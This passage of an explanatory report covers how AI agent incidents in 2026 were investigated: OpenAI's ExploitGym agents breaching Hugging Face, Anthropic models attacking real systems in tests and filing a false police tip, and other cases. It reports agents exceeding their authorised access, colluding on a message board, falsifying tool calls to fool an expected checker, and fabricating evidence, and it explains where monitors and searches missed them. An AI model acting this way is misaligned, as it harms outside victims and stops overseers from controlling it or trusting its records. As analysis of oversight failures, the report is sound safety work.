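In Meta's case, one engineer launched the agent, the agent posted an answer that nobody had approved, and another employee acted on it. An investigator could fairly criticise either employee. The first gave a colleague's question to an agent that was able to post. The second applied advice that carried a warning label, apparently without checking it well enough, though employees reasonably expect usable answers on an internal forum. Responsibility could also extend to the people who built the agent and decided whether it had to ask before posting, and to whoever designed access controls that one bad change could undo.

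At Amazon, one engineer had the permissions, Kiro reportedly chose the deletion, and the approver, if there was one, is unknown. The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. In many companies an administrator sets up roles and engineers use them, so the person who misconfigured this role may not have been the person who launched Kiro.

To blame the agent, an investigator would have to show that it chose an action that its instructions did not call for and that no person approved. To blame the user, the investigator would need evidence that the user requested or approved the action, or carelessly gave the agent the means to take it. A log entry with an engineer's name and a deletion is consistent with both conclusions, as is a summary that keeps only the outcome. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns that a report reduced to "the agent decided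 X" no longer distinguishes a decision somebody delegated from one the agent took by itself. It would keep separate entries for who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out and under whose authority.

Some legal scholarship traces an agent's actions only as far as the person behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, whose every action carries a cryptographic signature. Investigators could follow the signature back through each handover to a human principal, and the law could assign responsibility according to who held the key. This is a sensible way to decide who pays, because victims shouldn't have to wait for a theory of what the agent intended. But it doesn't show a manager who made the mistake, or an engineer what to repair. Even deciding who pays gets hard when agents delegate to one another, and *AI Identity* (2026)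 lists which human is responsible for a delegated action as an unsolved question.

Knowing who launched an agent may not settle what was at fault, even when only one person was involved. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site and its database. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev blamed his own over-reliance on the agent, since he had let it both make and execute the changes. He had clearly launched the agent, but explaining the deletion also required knowing about the laptop's settings and the missing safety checks.

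Amazon had a case closer to Meta's in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week. One of them locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan, citing CNBC, reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, and added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

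Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake in the draft or removed an embarrassing finding. It is just as hard for them to tell whether the blame for the advice belongs to the engineer who trusted the answer, the tool that presented old information as current, or the team that let the page go stale. If Amazon kept the tool's answer and the wiki page as it stood that day, its staff can check whether the page carried a date or a warning that the tool left out.

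## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: reconstructing the actions of hundreds of agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. The hard part was finding the relevant ones and working out the order of events.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment and without the safeguards that apply to customers. The agents could install software packages from an internal server running a product called Artifactory, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about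 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

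### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI describes four occasions on which its staff or security tools noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The technical report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
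| July 5 | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours |

The June 27 responders knew about the message board. But about a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of how much the agents' communication mattered. The evidence does not seem to have been passed between teams.

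Agents set up a new board on July 8, the day after testing resumed. OpenAI lists no alert between then and July 19, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert was for a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If those agents had been less conspicuous, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the earlier agents had done. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

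Investigators may also have lost some evidence in the repairs of early July. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, this erased every message on the earlier board, while OpenAI's own report says it preserved the old server's storage. Both could be true if the messages survive in the saved copy. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board messages from June 26 to July 6. They had to rely on OpenAI's word that nothing critical happened in those ten days.

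### How the two companies' records matched

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

The July 19 alert led OpenAI's staff to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that service's users, and the agents had been storing files in it with leaked login details. Among the files that responders saved from the account were credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on July 20, and the two companies found three matches:

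- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials because of its own incident.
- Hugging Face's investigators had come across the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.
- They had also come across the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where other intruders could have found them too. Anyone with the leaked login could also have used the storage account. The hostname is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the hostname or whether anyone there recognised it, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies could have made the connection sooner.

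Hugging Face's own reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions. A victim can learn a lot from its records, including which systems an intruder reached and when. Wijk and colleagues relied on the timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for the technical details of the attack. But investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to see the agents' instructions and private reasoning, which Hugging Face could not access.

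### Shared credentials and invented names

Before the July repairs, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory. Agents used it to build the first message board in May, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI doesn't discuss how sharing the credential affected attribution, but it presumably caused the same problem as an agent's use of an engineer's login, with far more possible users. OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution" of what models did on the network.

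The transcripts made up for some of this. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the transcript of the agent it believes first gained administrator access on June 26, so OpenAI's staff could evidently pick out one session despite the shared login.

OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, so the credential can't explain the trouble with the board that started on July 8. Agents posted there under names they had made up, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's name. On July 13 an agent announced that it had impersonated another by accident. A different agent wrote in its reasoning: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed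 messages. The signatures couldn't link messages to a particular transcript.

The invented names also misled the investigators, who kept seeing the word PHASEONE and took it for a stage of some large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised hundreds of others. They also needed the larger set of transcripts from that visit to be confident that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

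### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

One dataset was OpenAI's July 20 copy of the message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most were fragments, because each entry could hold only a little text and agents had to split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files.

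OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more. It chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. On the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

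For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at this point. The investigators also did not discover until then that agents had falsified parts of the record.

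The way a company selects records for outsiders can therefore change the findings, even if the company hides nothing. A search for known signs of an attack tends to find the agents that carried it out most visibly, and can easily miss agents that planned it or that worked on another project from which the attack grew.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding file fragments. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. The investigators wrote that it found only the author for another six and neither the author nor the action for one, but the table in their report lists seven messages with only an author, so its rows add up to 101. Some transcripts ended before the message appeared. In other cases,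 the agent's environment had reset and erased the most recent part of its history.

Wijk and colleagues estimate from this that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13. Some of those agents' actions are missing from the transcripts, which they estimate capture a bit over 90% of that activity.

With a sample of only 100, 93 successes are compatible, by the standard calculation, with a true rate of about 86% to 97%, and 99 successes with a rate above about 95%. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the activity lost to them at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with these ranges.

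The estimates apply only to the board. An agent that read messages and joined the attack without posting could not appear in the sample, though OpenAI's search for the board's location should have picked up its transcript. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the part of Artifactory it copied held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on that server. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they saw but did not examine it carefully. They also found agents passing files through outside services, which they believe was a small share of the total.

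### Transcripts without times

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time, but individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, an investigator can still follow a single agent from step to step, but when hundreds of agents are involved, the investigator cannot tell which of two agents discovered something and which one copied it.

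Wijk and colleagues estimated when steps happened by using moments when an agent learned the time by accident, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They treated these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time 10:00 at one step and 10:20 forty steps later, they would assign 10:05 to the tenth step after the first. This estimate could be badly wrong if one of the steps had taken a quarter of an hour.

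They tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. But OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes. OpenAI's systems evidently held exact times for at least some actions, even though the transcripts lacked them.

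Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a chronology of several days, but they matter more for deciding which agent started something. The investigators credit one agent with the first widely discussed demonstration of falsified tool calls, but at least three others seem to have managed it somewhat earlier. The investigators can't say whether those three publicised their work less well or the reconstructed times are wrong.

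Some questions required records other than the agents' transcripts. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. An agent's transcript ends when the agent does, so the explanation is more likely to be in the logs of the system that ran them.

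### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, which were the best evidence of motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym scored them, which they wanted to know because of a misunderstanding.

Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a checker to review their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked a company partly in the hope of learning how to fool this checker. OpenAI wasn't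 using one, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

This explanation relies on what the agents wrote as they worked and on a quick classification of that text. AI analysts sorted 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and many agents expressed both interests. The difference still matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them, while removing the impossible tasks might have.

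It is also harder than usual to say who instructed these agents. OpenAI's researchers launched them and told them to use only one specified flaw in the target software. Once on the board, the agents assigned work to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to a single organiser. Investigators could follow these chains because the messages and transcripts survived, whereas at Anthropic nobody can read what the main agent told the sub-agent that deleted the jobs. But neither report names the people who launched the runs or approved restarting them on July 7.

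### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differs from what really happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive an automatic checker that they believed existed, and their reasoning seldom mentioned deceiving people. Many agents also wanted to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that any succeeded.

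OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, writing that none of the manipulation it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since the falsified entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or attempts to alter existing entries. The sentence also comes from a discussion of behaviour in both training and testing, so it may refer partly to other runs. Both reports came out on August 26. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

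Tool calls are normally better evidence than an agent's reasoning, but only if the agent can't interfere with the system that runs its commands. In this incident the reasoning was sometimes more reliable. Agents wrote openly about falsifying results, and a search for attempts to doctor the reasoning found none. Without the chains of thought, an investigator would have had a harder time recognising the false entries, and would have had to compare them with logs on another system that the agents couldn't reach.

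The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, apparently without success. But by July 19 they had administrator access to the system that stored the board, and OpenAI made its copy on July 20. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

They are also fairly confident that they did not miss any large-scale falsification in the transcripts. They argue that if some agents had managed it, others would have partly succeeded, and the search would have found those moderately severe cases. The argument is reasonable as long as the search, done mostly by AI agents, was good.

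### AI analysts of the same model family

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the investigators' warning that this dependence could weaken the investigation.

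The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only samples. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless description. The first analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

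The results depended on what the investigators searched for and how they defined it. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search specifically for tampering found them, though it still missed some cases. Under a narrow definition, about 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions had given about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. None of those agents alerted a human.

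An analyst could also have misled the investigators on purpose, which would be more serious. The investigators did not notice this happening, but they aren't confident that they would have. The analysts ran on the same model that had just cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. Using another company's model for the analysts would have reduced this risk, though probably not the ordinary mistakes.

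Doing the work by hand in six days was not realistic. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, and they are less sure of their conclusions here than they would be about a smaller incident. The coverage estimates are probably among the more reliable results, because OpenAI repeated an earlier version of the tracing exercise and got a similar answer. The accounts of particular agents' goals are less reliable.

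### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which the company had added. The questions did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. They also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

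The investigators couldn't use the internal research model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. That was probably a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but it meant the investigators couldn't test an explanation by rerunning a session with that model, which is one of the better ways of finding a cause.

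OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark.

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders, but object that a company with so much at stake chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. They also think three people and six days were too few for an incident of this size. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), thezvi praises the outside report but complains that OpenAI's own report contained little self-reflection, especially about its decisions and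 safety culture. Because the outsiders were not free to examine OpenAI's decisions and OpenAI wrote little about those decisions itself, there is still no public explanation of why on-call staff let the June run continue.

The investigators accept much of this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for low-quality AI output. Cotra wrote that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to share data or call in investigators voluntarily. The investigators also admit in their report that they worried harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their main findings. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming.

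The two extra visits are good evidence of OpenAI's cooperation, since the company could have let the inquiry end after the two days originally planned. They also support the critics, because if the inquiry had ended then, the investigators would have worked from about 30% of the relevant activity and would not have known that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

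## Searching old records at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both searched old records for incidents that nobody had reported. This is harder than investigating a known incident. OpenAI already knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face when investigators started reading the transcripts.

A search of old records can miss an incident for several reasons. The company may never have made a record, as with the jobs deleted on Anthropic's cluster. It may have a transcript that the searchers left off their list. Or the transcript may sit in storage for months because nobody has a reason to read it. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened until somebody finds the incident.

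### Three incidents found in two days

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began checking two days later whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached it, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

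The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

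The oldest of these transcripts dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. By July 30 it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so it couldn't have relied on the victims to alert it. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to an AI company's test.

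Once Anthropic decided to look, though, the search took only two days, which is a good reason to keep transcripts even when nobody has time to read them.

### The transcripts missing from the July review

In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents when they found a set that the July review had missed, from sessions that had also had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. It happened about three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had known about in July.

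In a September 9 post, Anthropic said the July scan had "relied on an agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an AI agent typically chooses where to look and which files to open, whereas a conventional program applies the same test to every file on a list. The agent can save a lot of time, but its summary won't mention files it never found. It may stop too early or lack information about a storage location, and either could account for the missing set.

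The scope of the July review was also a problem. Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments had it. A search based on such beliefs will tend to miss the environments staff were most wrong about. Anthropic said the missed transcripts "also turned out to have internet access", which suggests that this may have happened here.

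### Widening the search to 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access in the text, such as public network addresses, so the search no longer depended on what anyone had believed about each environment. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

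This is far better evidence than the July review, but each stage could still miss things. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed, and it could have missed internet use that left no address in the transcript. Internet use usually leaves one, but an agent that installs a software package by name might see only a message that the installation succeeded. To measure this, Anthropic could take sessions that went online according to its network logs and count how many the first stage flagged.

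The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, which can fail on this sort of material. Anthropic separately tested some new offline monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and they would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led them to classify it as harmless. The September scan did catch that incident, so it was evidently less prone to this error. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it widened the search. Finding them again is a minimum test, and is weaker evidence of how the scan would handle an unfamiliar kind of harm.

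### Reading the same transcripts again

Anthropic also changed its mind about transcripts it had found in July. It first concluded that Claude had attacked real systems largely because Claude thought they were part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written about them.

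Anthropic now thinks, partly because of experiments, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through its transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model single tool results from the incident without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack.

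The September account of the Opus 4.7 incident adds that the model deleted records at the real company. The July account described only the theft of credentials and access to the database.

These experiments required the full tool results and a working copy of the model. Even with both, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training. A quick search can establish that a break-in took place, but the first explanation of the model's motives is much less reliable.

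### A false murder tip that nobody read

On July 18, five days before Anthropic began its cybersecurity review, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

In a task unrelated to hacking, Anthropic had asked Claude to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says Claude was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. One of the pages was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched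 the description near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

The record was good enough for Anthropic to identify the model, the instructions and the exact words of the tip, and to compare those words with the page. An investigator could fairly conclude from it that the instructions had a gap and that the model had also made something up, but nobody drew those conclusions for ten weeks.

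The police also had a copy. They told the Associated Press, in a story published by Fortune as *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on Wednesday, October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had therefore stored the evidence for more than two months. If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic found the tip nine days before contacting the police, who were told 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

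Fortune doesn't give Anthropic's reason for the delay. It is partly understandable, because the tip caused no visible damage and nobody complained, so no outside event prompted a search. The July review would not have found this session because it covered only cybersecurity tests. The September scan covered "many" tests of other kinds, but its list may have left this session out. If the session was included, the web addresses in its transcript should have sent it to the second stage, where one form on a public website could easily have looked trivial compared with a break-in.

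The tip doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but it shows how much that wording leaves out. In October the company described four kinds of lesser misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026):

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
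- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and reports that those identified so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the link shorteners, but the owner of a server on which Claude ran commands might disagree. The owner might also reasonably have assumed in September that, after a search of 481 million transcripts, they would have been notified if their server had been affected.

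Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Contractors' chats without safety flags

Anthropic also searched records from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. These records were mostly chats, not agent sessions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

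One setting had switched off both the filters and their logging, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to check. It had kept the conversations, so it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message a human had sent during the period, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content.

Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

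Scanning only the human messages is a sensible shortcut for chats, because someone who wants help with a weapon generally has to ask for it, but it would work badly for agents. In the Philadelphia case, the human instructions were harmless, and the false statement appeared only in what Claude typed into the form. So a scan of agent sessions has to cover the tool calls and their results, which usually make up most of the text.

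The Next Web gives no estimate of how many harmful conversations the scan would have missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges is a weak check when harm is rare. If staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one exchange in 1,000 was harmful, but that would still allow for up to 133,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. Staff would learn more by planting a few hundred invented harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many Claude flagged.

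Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, before the scan and while the filters were still off. The company now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

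Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them direct access to models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and used the models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it learned of it.

### Counting incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later attributed the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as it learns more. This led OpenAI to review what else its agents had done in training and testing. The review was still under way in late September, and OpenAI expected that it could take months.

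The published figures from the review measure different things. OpenAI published some of its findings with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16. Most of the other figures come from Mills (2026), *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*.

| Figure | What it counts | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reports that OpenAI published on behaviour seen in the previous six months | September 16 |
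| About two dozen | Incidents that OpenAI had found, according to an unnamed person cited by Reuters | Mid-September |
| Dozens | Outside parties that OpenAI had notified | September 25 |
| 53 | Instances of agents posting ChatGPT users' images to hosting sites | September 25 |

An agent can affect several websites in one incident, so the number of parties notified is not the number of incidents. The closest available count is an estimate of about two dozen, but it didn't come from OpenAI, and the total has probably risen since then because months of review were still ahead. Mills was already writing of "dozens of incidents" on September 25. The six reports cover the cases OpenAI had chosen to publish, not necessarily all the cases it had found.

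Agents posted the 53 images to outside hosting sites as part of a wider leak of training and testing data. The images belonged to ChatGPT users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Because the links were unlisted, strangers were unlikely to find the images, and the owners had almost no way of learning that they had been posted. OpenAI's own records may have been the only practical way to discover the leak. The images could stay online until somebody found the relevant record, and on September 25 OpenAI was still trying to get the last of them removed.

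In *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, Constantin (2026) reports that other agents used public keys to read US Census data and that they reposted data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

OpenAI is notifying people on a rolling basis, starting with cases in which agents may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). That order is reasonable, but while the review continues, a website owner who hasn't heard from OpenAI can't assume the site was unaffected.

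OpenAI already knew about some of the behaviour it later treated as incidents. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents had edited a public wiki, and that the company filed this under research rather than security. OpenAI said it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards (the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks). The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, went through the ordinary security incident process. Anyone who counted incidents using only the security team's files would have missed the wiki edits, although the company had a record of them and people there had read it.

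Outsiders have found cases as well. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, told Mills they had found details about OpenAI agents that breached an Australian government website.

### What "no other cases" depends on

Suppose a company has run a million agent sessions, has 950,000 of them on its list, and finds no harm in a perfect search of those. It would be reasonable to assume that the other 50,000 are probably fine too if they were a random sample of all the sessions.

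The sessions missing from a list are seldom a random sample. They tend to be missing because someone ran them with a new tool, in a partner's environment or under an unusual setting, and safeguards are often missing in the same places. Anthropic's contractor platforms were absent from its February risk assessment and also had no working filters. The agents that deleted the cluster jobs ran without logging or approval steps. Missing sessions are therefore probably more dangerous, on average, than listed ones, so finding no problems in 95% of sessions is weaker evidence than it sounds.

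A company that searches only the transcripts it holds can also miss what its models did in other organisations' tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident out of its September analysis and planned to assess it later.

A company can check its list of agent sessions against records that it keeps for other purposes. The servers that run a model generally count how much text they process for each account. If they processed 100 billion tokens in a week and the stored transcripts account for only 93 billion, some sessions are missing, and the breakdown by account shows roughly whose they are. The company can also check network logs for times when a test machine contacted an outside website but no transcript covers the activity, and then look for the missing session. Neither method recovers what the agent did, but both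 show how much is missing.

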